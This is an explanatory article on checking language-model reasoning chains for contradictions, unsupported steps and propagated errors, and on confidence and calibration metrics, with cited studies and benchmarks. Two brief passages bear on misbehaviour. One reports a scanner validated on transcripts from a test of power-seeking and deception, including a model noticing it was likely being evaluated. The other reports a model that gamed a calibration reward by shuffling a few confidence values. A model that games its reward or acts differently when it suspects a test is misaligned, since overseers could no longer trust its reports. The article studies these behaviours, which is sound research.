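# Using intermediate reasoning steps in language models to check consistency and carry uncertainty forward

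## What a reasoning step is and how a model's confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before answering a question, it often writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of reasoning or chain of thought. The steps help the model reach the answer, and they let an outsider check whether one step contradicts another or fails to follow from it. Each step can also have a number that estimates how likely it is to be right.

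Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues then showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that a prompt could elicit such steps. They put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before the question, and Google's PaLM 540B reached the best result of the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Later reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 (2024) and the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), write long chains without such a prompt. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards chains whose final answer an automatic checker accepts. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) treats this as the decisive shift in the field. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement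 Learning* (2026) notes that a reward for the final answer does not identify which step caused success or failure, so a chain can receive the full reward despite a mistake in the middle.

### How a model produces a chain

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it, and the computation repeats. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the uncertainty of an output to four sources: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding rule. Because the decoding rule usually involves chance, asking the same question twice can produce two different chains of reasoning.

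The blog post *What Is Reasoning* describes the chain as ordinary output between special marker tokens. Most commercial providers hide the chain from users.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it. Tokens group into steps, so the product groups into steps as well. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, write it this way for a chain of T steps:

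P(chain, answer | question) = P(step 1 | question) × P(step 2 | question, step 1) × … × P(step T | question, steps 1 to T−1) × P(answer | question, all steps)

Every factor depends on all the earlier steps, so an early mistake carries forward. If step 1 is wrong, the model computes step 2 from it. A factor measures how likely the model was to write a step, which can differ a good deal from how likely the step is to be true. For example, a model that has learned a common mistake will write it with high probability.

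### A running example

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) illustrates faulty reasoning with a school algebra problem, which *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts. The problem is to find x when x/(3x−7) = 2/5.

| | Correct chain | Faulty chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | x/(3x−7) = 2/5 | x/(3x−7) = 3/5 |
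| Step 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 |
| Step 3 | x = 14 | x = 5 |

The faulty chain has a miscopied fraction in step 1 and a calculation error in step 2, where the right-hand side should be 9x − 21 even with 3/5. Step 3 contains no new mistake, because 5x = 9x − 20 does give x = 5. The answer is wrong only because step 2 is wrong, which is called a propagated error.

You et al. define a claim as the assertion of a proposition. The question supplies base claims, which a checker takes as true, and the model adds derived claims. Here the base claims are the numerator, the denominator and the value 2/5. The premises of a claim are the earlier claims or givens it relies on. Step 3 relies on step 2, step 2 on step 1, and step 1 on the question. A step can contain more than one claim. If the model had written "cross-multiplying gives 5x = 3(3x−7), so 5x = 9x − 20", that line would contain two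 claims, and the new mistake would be in the second.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The algebra divides into three lines, but real chains often run to thousands of tokens of loose prose, and researchers have no agreed way to divide them. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, note that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. They define a step as the text between two occurrences of a chosen delimiter token. The usual choices are sentence endings and blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that where a model puts its blank lines depends on the format of its training text, so the same rule can yield fine steps from one model and coarse steps from another.

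Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, measured how much the rule for splitting a chain into steps matters. He reran a published method that takes a reading after every step, using four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and splitting at blank lines. The median chain had 2 steps for Mistral-7B and 7 for Qwen2.5-7B; splitting at every new line would have given 8 and 25. The method needs at least two readings per chain, so Cochran lost 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems, against less than 2% for each of the other three models. This happened because his prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, and Mistral did so without adding blank lines, so the program treated a whole solution as a single step.

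In the running example, such a coarse division would group all three steps of the faulty chain together. A checker could mark the group wrong, but it could not locate the miscopied fraction or record that step 3 follows from step 2.

Several groups divide the reasoning by content instead. Under the rules in *StepWiser* (2025), a language model starts a new chunk whenever the purpose of the reasoning shifts. The prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) keeps the chain's own numbering or paragraphs where it has them, and otherwise counts each inference as one step. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) uses tokens where the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out to help place the cuts. Checkers that work on claims need smaller pieces, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) splits sentences into minimal factual units that make sense on their own.

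*Graph of Verification* (2025) recommends the smallest possible units for formal proofs and programmatic calculations, and whole paragraphs for looser prose, which is hard to split reliably. The running example counts as a calculation. In either case, a step count is hard to interpret without the rule used to split the text.

### Token probability, entropy and semantic entropy

Suppose that when the model copies the numerator of 2/5 in the faulty chain, it gives probability 0.7 to the token "2" and 0.3 to "3" (invented numbers), and happens to sample "3". The token it wrote has a probability of only 0.3, which flags the miscopy.

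The probability of a longer stretch is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 give 0.68. This product shrinks as the stretch gets longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36, even though each token is likely. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.88 for the three-token stretch. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

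Entropy measures how spread out a whole set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability. It is 0.61 for the 0.7/0.3 split, 0.69 for an even split, and only 0.06 for 0.99/0.01. Unlike token probability, entropy doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. It would be 0.61 whether or not the model had copied the 2 correctly, so it marks risky places even when the model happened to write the correct token.

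Both quantities depend on wording, and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. If its possible answers are "Paris" (0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy is still 0.94, even though 0.9 of the probability is on Paris. Their remedy, semantic entropy, adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. In the second case, this gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

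To compute it, they sample several answers from the model and pass each pair to a smaller model that judges entailment, meaning whether one statement must be true if the other is. Two answers go into the same group when each entails the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-labelled answers, this grouping was 92.7% accurate for one question-answering dataset and 95.5% for another.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, however well the answers are grouped. If a model miscopies the fraction every time, every sampled chain may end in x = 5, and the semantic entropy is then 0 even though the answer is wrong.

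### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities, agreement between samples and a number that the model states when asked can all serve as a confidence score. Such a score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that answers with confidence 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

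ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.5, of which 50 are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 in the first bin and by 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

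A model's confidence scores can have a low ECE without helping anyone decide which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and states 0.7 for every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its scores lack discrimination, meaning they aren't higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Conversely, a model that states 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

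Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the model's confidence did not get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The model kept stating a few high values and shifted among them until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. When the researchers moved it from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, its success rate dropped by 39.1%, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

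Reasoning before answering can change how well a confidence measure is calibrated. In tests of models that read both images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings. For one model on a visual mathematics benchmark, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. The calibration of agreement between samples, however, improved in all sixteen comparisons. A confidence measure that worked for short answers therefore needs to be tested again when the model reasons first. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the method with the best discrimination was not the best calibrated, so the ranking of methods depends on the metric.

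### AUROC and PR-AUC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four right–wrong pairs are in the proper order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5. Halving all the scores doesn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

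*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) uses AUROC because the confidence a model states is often on the wrong scale. With one chain per question, the stated confidence of three open-weight reasoning models averaged an AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. On law questions it was 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

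When the task is to find wrong steps, many papers report PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall across all flagging thresholds. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

PR-AUC has no fixed baseline, because a random detector scores the share of targets in the data (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). The paper gives the example of a detector that catches 60% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 40% of the other items. With 10 targets among 20 items, its precision is 0.6. With 5 targets among 20, it catches 3 and raises 6 false alarms, so its precision falls to 0.33, although the detector is no worse.

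Ni and colleagues show this in real reasoning chains written by Qwen3-8B. The process reward model in the last column is a separate model trained to score reasoning steps.

| Task | Random scores | Semantic entropy | Process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.061 | 0.116 | 0.702 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.173 | 0.257 | 0.531 |
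| Meeting planning | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.757 |

Semantic entropy improves more over random scoring on GSM8K than on meeting planning, even though its raw score is lower on GSM8K (0.116 versus 0.610). Its GSM8K score is nearly double the random score. On meeting planning, more than half the steps are wrong, so the random score is already high and semantic entropy barely exceeds it.

The small numbers may also be unreliable because another model, DeepSeek-R1, decided which steps were wrong. It agreed with human labels on about 95% of the 17,067 steps used to check it, but only about 6% of steps in this task are wrong, so a few per cent of bad labels could change the scores noticeably.

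### Two uses of the steps

In the faulty chain, the 3/5 in step 1 conflicts with the 2/5 in the question, and substituting x = 5 into the fraction gives 5/8. A program can find both conflicts by comparing claims, without knowing that the answer is 14. Checking consistency in this way is the first use of steps.

The other use, carrying uncertainty forward, starts from the confidence of 0.3 that the model gave to the miscopied digit in step 1. Step 3 looks like the safest step on its own, because x = 5 certainly follows from step 2. But the model's confidence in step 3 is useful only when combined with the doubt about step 1.

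## Contradictions within a chain of reasoning

A contradiction is a set of two or more claims that cannot all be true, such as the 3/5 in step 1 of the faulty chain and the 2/5 in the question. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) cites Aristotle's classical statement of the principle, that nothing can both have a property and lack it at the same time and in the same respect. The conditions about time and respect matter for reasoning chains. A model that solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can correctly write both "x = 2" and "x = 3", because the equation has two solutions. In a problem with a single solution, those two lines would contradict each other.

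### Four things that look like contradictions

Long chains contain many passages that conflict on the surface, and a checker that flags them all will raise false alarms on sound reasoning.

Reasoning models often correct themselves. A model might write "x/(3x−7) = 3/5. Wait, that is wrong, the question has 2/5." The two fractions conflict, but the model has withdrawn the first. *AbductionBench*, which tests models on finding the best explanation for some evidence, uses a language model judge that reports an unresolved contradiction only if a later step conflicts with an earlier claim and the model never acknowledges it. If the model acknowledges the conflict and changes course, the judge reports backtracking instead.

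A chain of reasoning can also include an assumption made in order to refute it, as in "Suppose x = 5. Then the fraction is 5/8, but it should be 2/5, so x is not 5." This text contains both "x = 5" and "x is not 5", but "x = 5" is only an assumption. A checker that first splits the chain into standalone claims can easily lose the word "suppose" and then flag a valid argument as contradictory.

A refinement adds detail to an earlier claim without contradicting it. For example, "x = 14" refines the earlier claim "x is greater than 10", since both claims are true.

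The remaining case is an answer that departs from the reasoning before it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The question showed the model some build-system code and asked which stage of its development such a text would come from. The reasoning summary first leaned towards pretraining, then concluded that the framing of the question pointed to evaluation, but the model answered "pretraining". Strictly, that answer conflicts with the last step. Santano gives the case a separate label, "reasoning reversal", because the fault lies between the reasoning and the answer, and the steps themselves may be sound.

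### What a contradiction proves

If some claims contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't identify which. In the faulty chain, step 1 implies 5x = 9x − 21, which contradicts 5x = 9x − 20 in step 2. Someone who saw only these two lines could not tell which to reject. Both are in fact false, because the true solution, x = 14, satisfies neither. Step 1 also conflicts with the question, and in that case the checker can reject step 1 because it takes the question as given.

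He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, work with minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are groups of conflicting claims where removing any one claim ends the conflict. Their method deletes as few claims as it can to restore consistency, but it may delete a true claim and keep a false one. A contradiction also doesn't prove the final answer wrong, since it may be in a side calculation that the model never used.

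Steps that don't contradict one another can still be wrong. If the model had made no slip in step 2 of the faulty chain, it would have written 3/5, then 5x = 9x − 21, then x = 21/4. These steps are consistent but all false, and only a comparison with the question exposes the miscopied fraction. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a coherent but useless description of an imaginary world, in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

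*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how often wrong chains contain only true equations. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak open-weight model, solved 27.8% of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions at the first attempt. A computer algebra system then checked every equation in the chains. In 67.1% of the wrong chains, every equation was true. One question asks how much a woman earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The arithmetic is right and uses every number in the question, but multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense, and the correct answer is $18.

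Hegde also trained a detector on signals such as the share of equations that are true and whether each step uses only numbers from the question or an earlier step. Its AUROC was 0.741. It flagged only 12% of chains that carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18.3% of correct chains. The exact figures come from one weak model. Stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so an even larger share of their errors may be wrong plans that this kind of detector misses.

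To get around the problem, she looked for a conflict outside the chain. She changed one number in the question, reran the chain's own arithmetic with the new number, and asked the model the changed question. With 32 eggs, the method in the chain gives $178, but the model answered $72, so the chain fails the test. Among the 847 questions where she could run this test, chains that passed were correct 60.6% of the time, against 31.6% overall. However, the test also rejected 45.5% of the correct chains. No policy for retrying the flagged questions raised accuracy significantly, because the model rarely corrected a wrong answer on the second attempt.

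### Comparing claims in pairs

The oldest automatic method uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two sentences and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Given "the fraction equals 2/5" and "the fraction equals 3/5", it should put most of the probability on contradiction.

*ROSCOE* (2022), a set of metrics for reasoning chains, turns these labels into a score for the whole chain:

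self-consistency = 1 − (highest contradiction probability among all pairs of steps)

One score for a whole chain takes the maximum contradiction probability over all pairs of steps, because a single contradiction is enough to spoil the chain. A companion score compares each step with each sentence of the source text. *ReCEval* (2023) scores each step separately by comparing its conclusion with the question and all earlier conclusions. It skips the premises that a step repeats, since they mostly restate the question.

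The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of claims. With n claims there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 claims make 45 pairs and 40 claims make 780. The order of the two sentences can also change the classifier's output, although contradiction is symmetric in logic. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, therefore average over both orders, which would bring the 780 pairs to 1,560 classifications. (They compare explanations that a model wrote separately, under the assumption that a statement is true and then that it is false.)

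False alarms are probably a worse problem than computing time. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs as contradictions. A fully consistent chain of 40 claims has 780 pairs, so it would get about eight false flags on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting none would be only about 0.04%. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) raises this objection to pairwise checking, noting that the chance of at least one detection grows with the size of the set.

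*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) reduces computation by scoring only consecutive steps, which gives 39 pairs for 40 steps, and accumulating the scores along the chain. As a result, it never directly compares conflicting claims that are far apart. In the faulty chain, x = 5 conflicts with the 2/5 in the question, three lines earlier.

### Contradictions that no pair reveals

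Consider three claims:

- A is taller than B.
- B is taller than C.
- C is taller than A.

A chain of reasoning can contradict itself even if no two of its steps contradict each other. For example, three steps might be that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. Any two of these can be true together, but all three would make A taller than itself. A natural language inference (NLI) model that labelled every pair correctly would find no contradiction.

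He et al. prove that for every N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which each pair is consistent but the whole set is not. For example, if four people have only three rooms, the six claims of the form "these two are in different rooms" cannot all be true, though any five of them can.

Their harder example works like a ring of lamps. Each claim sets one lamp to the same state as the lamp before it or to the opposite state, and the last claim links back to the first lamp. The set is consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Switching any one claim between "same" and "opposite" changes whether the set is consistent, so a checker that skips a claim can't tell whether it is.

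Checking every subset of claims for contradictions is impractical, because 40 claims have about a trillion subsets. He and colleagues instead ask a language model whether a whole set is consistent and, if it isn't, search for the conflict by halving the set. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If each half is consistent, the conflict involves claims from both, so the program keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. If the model's judgments were always correct, the number of questions would grow with the size of the conflict multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the set. In practice, language models make mistakes, and the group tested the method on claims from fact-checking datasets and retrieved documents, so its value on reasoning chains is still uncertain.

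Claims about order are easier to check for contradictions. Lin and colleagues draw an arrow for each claim that one thing comes before another, and the claims conflict exactly when the arrows form a loop. Logic solvers can find joint contradictions among a wider range of claims once the text is translated into formulas.

### Reading the whole chain at once

The other approach is to give the full chain to a language model and ask whether the chain contradicts itself. This takes one call instead of the 780 comparisons, and the model can in principle detect a conflict among any number of claims.

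Models can detect blatant contradictions in a chain of reasoning very well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a test in which models that read images and text received an image, a reasoning chain with a planted error and the final judgement, and had to say whether there was an error and of what type. They identified contradictions in 100% of calls and invented details in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%. To spot an omission, a model has to notice that something is missing rather than point to something in the text.

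Santano's results are far less encouraging. Her scanner is a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, which reads a question, the reasoning and the answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is correct, and not to count hedging or weighing several options as inconsistency. The model then checks for six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. To validate the scanner, she built a benchmark of 60 transcripts from a test of behaviours such as power-seeking and deception. Most of the inconsistent ones are real DeepSeek V4 Pro transcripts whose reasoning or answer she altered.

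| Kind of inconsistency, in the order of checking | Meaning | Share the scanner found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent reasoning | The text never engages with the question | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible directions before the answer | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent, without an explicit contradiction | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer another | 75% |
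| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores points that the reasoning raised | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

The scanner's overall precision was 0.96 and its recall was 0.71, but it labelled none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning correctly. Santano suggests that the category's boundary is fuzzy or that her altered examples were too subtle. Five cases are very few, and the scanner may have put some of them under another label. Still, the gap between 0% and 100% suggests that success depends heavily on how openly the claims conflict, and perhaps on how many other labels the judge can choose from.

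She then ran the scanner on transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, covering moral dilemmas, questions about the models' own situation and a simulated company scenario. It marked between 0% and 26% of transcripts as inconsistent, depending on the model and the test, mostly because the reasoning was absent or perfunctory. The 26% was for Gemini, whose provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, which may be why the reasoning looked thin. The scanner rarely flagged contradictory reasoning, but it had missed every known example, so this result doesn't show that such reasoning is rare.

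*AbductionBench* measures the share of steps in a chain of reasoning that a later step contradicts without acknowledgement. Eight models wrote chains for the 21 of its 27 datasets that supply all the evidence at the start. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, then split each chain into steps and marked the contradicted ones. This share was already higher in the first steps of chains with wrong answers, before the model had settled on any explanation, and the paper describes it as the earliest sign of an eventual error.

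The judge can mark an early step only after reading the later ones, so the sign can't be used early even though it appears early in the chain. The paper shows the difference between right and wrong chains on a relative colour scale, without absolute rates, and its authors reviewed samples of the judge's output but did not evaluate the judge systematically. In their worked example, a puzzle about a stolen book, the model treats a note in one chapter as decisive evidence against the wrong suspect and never reconsiders. This is an unsupported premise, and no two claims in the chain clearly conflict, so the measure may pick up bad assumptions along with real contradictions.

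### Models given contradictory premises

In two further studies the contradiction is in the question itself, so the researchers know for certain that it is there. Lin and colleagues described a fictional map through relations between successive objects, such as "5 units east and 2 units north". They gave n relations for n objects. That many relations must close a loop somewhere, and the map is contradictory if the distances around the loop don't cancel. The model had to either infer the relation between two objects or point out that the information was inconsistent. Over 380 samples, the share of contradictions that each model caught was:

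| Model | Contradictions flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| o4-mini | 99% |

OpenAI's reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. The 380 samples may overlap a good deal, because 20 objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs and the paper uses a fictional map of 20 objects elsewhere. Since every sample was contradictory, the scores don't measure how often a model would wrongly call a consistent map inconsistent.

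Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models on rules about meaningless labels. The prompt has five rules ("if X0 then X1", and so on up to X5), the fact that X0 holds, some irrelevant rules, and one extra premise that X2 is false. The model must say whether X5 is True, False or Indeterminate. The contradiction involves four premises, because the model has to derive X1 from X0 and then X2 from X1 before it can detect the conflict. Only Indeterminate counted as correct.

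The seven instruction-tuned models, trained to give direct answers, scored between 0% and 0.3%, although they had scored 100% on a consistent chain of 128 rules. They usually followed the rules to the end and answered True. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The effect of the contradiction's position varied by model. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output caught 90% of contradictions placed after the rules and 55% of those placed before them. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 did better when the contradiction came first.

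These numbers probably understate how often the models detected contradictions. The prompt had no instruction to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, so True is a defensible answer. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 output tokens, which left little room to write out steps. But unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o identified only 15% of the contradictory maps even though Lin and colleagues had offered it "inconsistent" as an answer.

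## Whether a step follows from the steps before it

A chain can be free of contradictions and still be wrong, so a checker also has to ask whether each step has support in what comes before it. Steps fail this test in three ways, and the faulty chain has an example of each:

- Step 1 is ungrounded. It has 3/5 where the question has 2/5.
- Step 2 is invalid. It doesn't follow from step 1.
- Step 3 is a propagated error. It follows from step 2, which is wrong.

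Comparing step 1 with the question reveals the miscopy, and redoing the algebra reveals the error in step 2. Step 3 contains no new mistake, so neither check helps with it. To reject step 3, a checker has to record that step 2 failed.

The simplest checker is a general-purpose language model that reads the question, the chain so far and the next step, and judges whether that step has an error. At step 3, such a judge will usually accept x = 5 because it solves the equation above it. Some prompts make this the right response. For example, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, told their judge to look only at the transition from the previous step to the next. But judges do no better when the prompt explicitly lists propagated errors as a category. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning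 with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o recognised only 13% of the propagated errors in wrong GSM8K solutions, while it labelled 96% of the correct steps correctly.

### Judging a step on its premises alone

Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to give the judge less to read. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to decide whether the step is right. (The formal definition draws premises only from earlier steps, so the question has to count as one of them if a judge is to catch the 3/5.)

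They tried two ways of finding the premises. In one, a language model reads the question, the chain so far and the new step, and lists all the premises at once. GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises this way on GSM8K and 90% on the harder MATH problems. It also listed some unnecessary premises, but these do little harm, whereas a missing premise can make the step impossible to check. The other way is to ask separately whether each earlier step is a premise. This takes many more calls and did worse overall, because the models tended to include indirect premises. In the running example, that would mean listing step 1 as a premise of step 3, although step 3 depends on it only through step 2.

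The checking then has three parts:

1. The judge reads the step by itself and looks for mathematical errors.
2. The judge reads the step with its premises and looks for logical inconsistency.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step has passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program marks it as a propagated error.

So the language model never has to recognise a propagated error. If it rejects step 2, the program takes care of step 3.

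To test this, the group had Llama-3.1-8B write solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and had OpenAI's o1-preview label every step. The results below give the share of each kind of step that the judge labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers.

| Judge and what it reads | Correct steps | New errors | Propagated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 97% | 61% | 12% |
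| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong solutions, rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. The paper reports an overall gain of 6 to 16 percentage points. Using the reference premises instead of the ones the model found made little difference, so finding premises doesn't seem to be what limits accuracy.

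The comparison, though, doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter context. The full-context judge answered one question with four possible labels, while the premise method asks two questions and rejects a step if either finds a problem, so it has two chances to catch an error or raise a false alarm. False alarms hurt small models most. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on fully correct MATH solutions fell from 91% to 51%. The reference labels are also imperfect, since the researchers disagreed with o1-preview's error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked.

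### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score reasoning steps. It typically takes the question and the chain up to the current step as input, and its score is the probability it assigns to a token meaning "no error". Ye and colleagues multiply the step scores to score the whole solution, while other groups use the lowest step score.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known early example. They had people label about 800,000 steps in GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. Researchers still train on it, partly because such labels are expensive.

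Math-Shepherd, a process reward model from 2024, replaced the human labels with an estimate. From each step, a language model samples several continuations to the end, and the label is the share that reach the known right answer:

label of a step = continuations with the right answer / continuations sampled

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model samples eight continuations from the ungrounded step 1 in the faulty chain. In three of them, it uses the question to correct the fraction to 2/5 and reaches the correct answer, x = 14, so the label is 3/8, or 0.375. A correct step before a hard calculation could get the same label if most continuations got the calculation wrong. The label therefore estimates how likely this model is to reach the correct answer from a step, which is related to whether the step is true but not the same.

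The method doesn't work for proofs. If the task is to show that the square root of 2 is irrational, every continuation can end with "therefore it is irrational", whatever came before, and there is no final answer to compare. Ni and colleagues point out that planning tasks have the same problem, because the end result doesn't show which steps were sound. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object more generally that models trained this way only learn whether a step could lead to a right answer.

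A correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check solutions with correct final answers for mistakes. They found mistakes in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rates for current models may well differ.

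Several 2026 papers look for step labels that are better or easier to obtain. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move the model towards the known answer, and this method beat continuation sampling on both main benchmarks. But it needs a known answer, so it doesn't obviously help with proofs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distils a language model's own judgements into a reward model without any step labels. The reward model beat the prompted judge by 8 to 14 points, depending on the dataset. However, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a model with large-scale step supervision was still the strongest overall at locating errors, and that training on pseudo-labels gave very low scores.

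Unlike the premise method, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge more to read. For each step, the judge reads the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. The later steps help because reasoning models often take detours that look like errors until the chain comes back to them. Adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the judge put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%.

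The earlier verdicts serve the same purpose as Mukherjee and colleagues' program, since a judge that reads "Step 2: incorrect" has a reason to reject step 3, but they are less reliable. The model found the first error but failed to carry it through to later steps in 45.1% of cases without the verdicts and 35.5% with them. A wrong verdict can also mislead the judge on every later step. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, addresses this by scoring each step only on claims it has already accepted.

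### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Most comparisons of step judges use two benchmarks, which test different abilities.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from the four datasets just listed. A judge has to identify the earliest wrong step or say that the whole solution is correct. Zheng and colleagues stop at the earliest error because they consider the status of later steps debatable, since a step can follow correctly from a wrong value. For the faulty chain, the expected answer is step 1, and a judge gets no credit for assessing steps 2 and 3. At least three experts with doctoral-level training annotated each solution, and the group discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts couldn't agree. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the hardest cases.

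The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on fully correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues call it F1, although the usual F1 combines precision and recall. A judge that accepts every solution has 100% accuracy on the correct ones and 0% on the faulty ones, so it scores 0.

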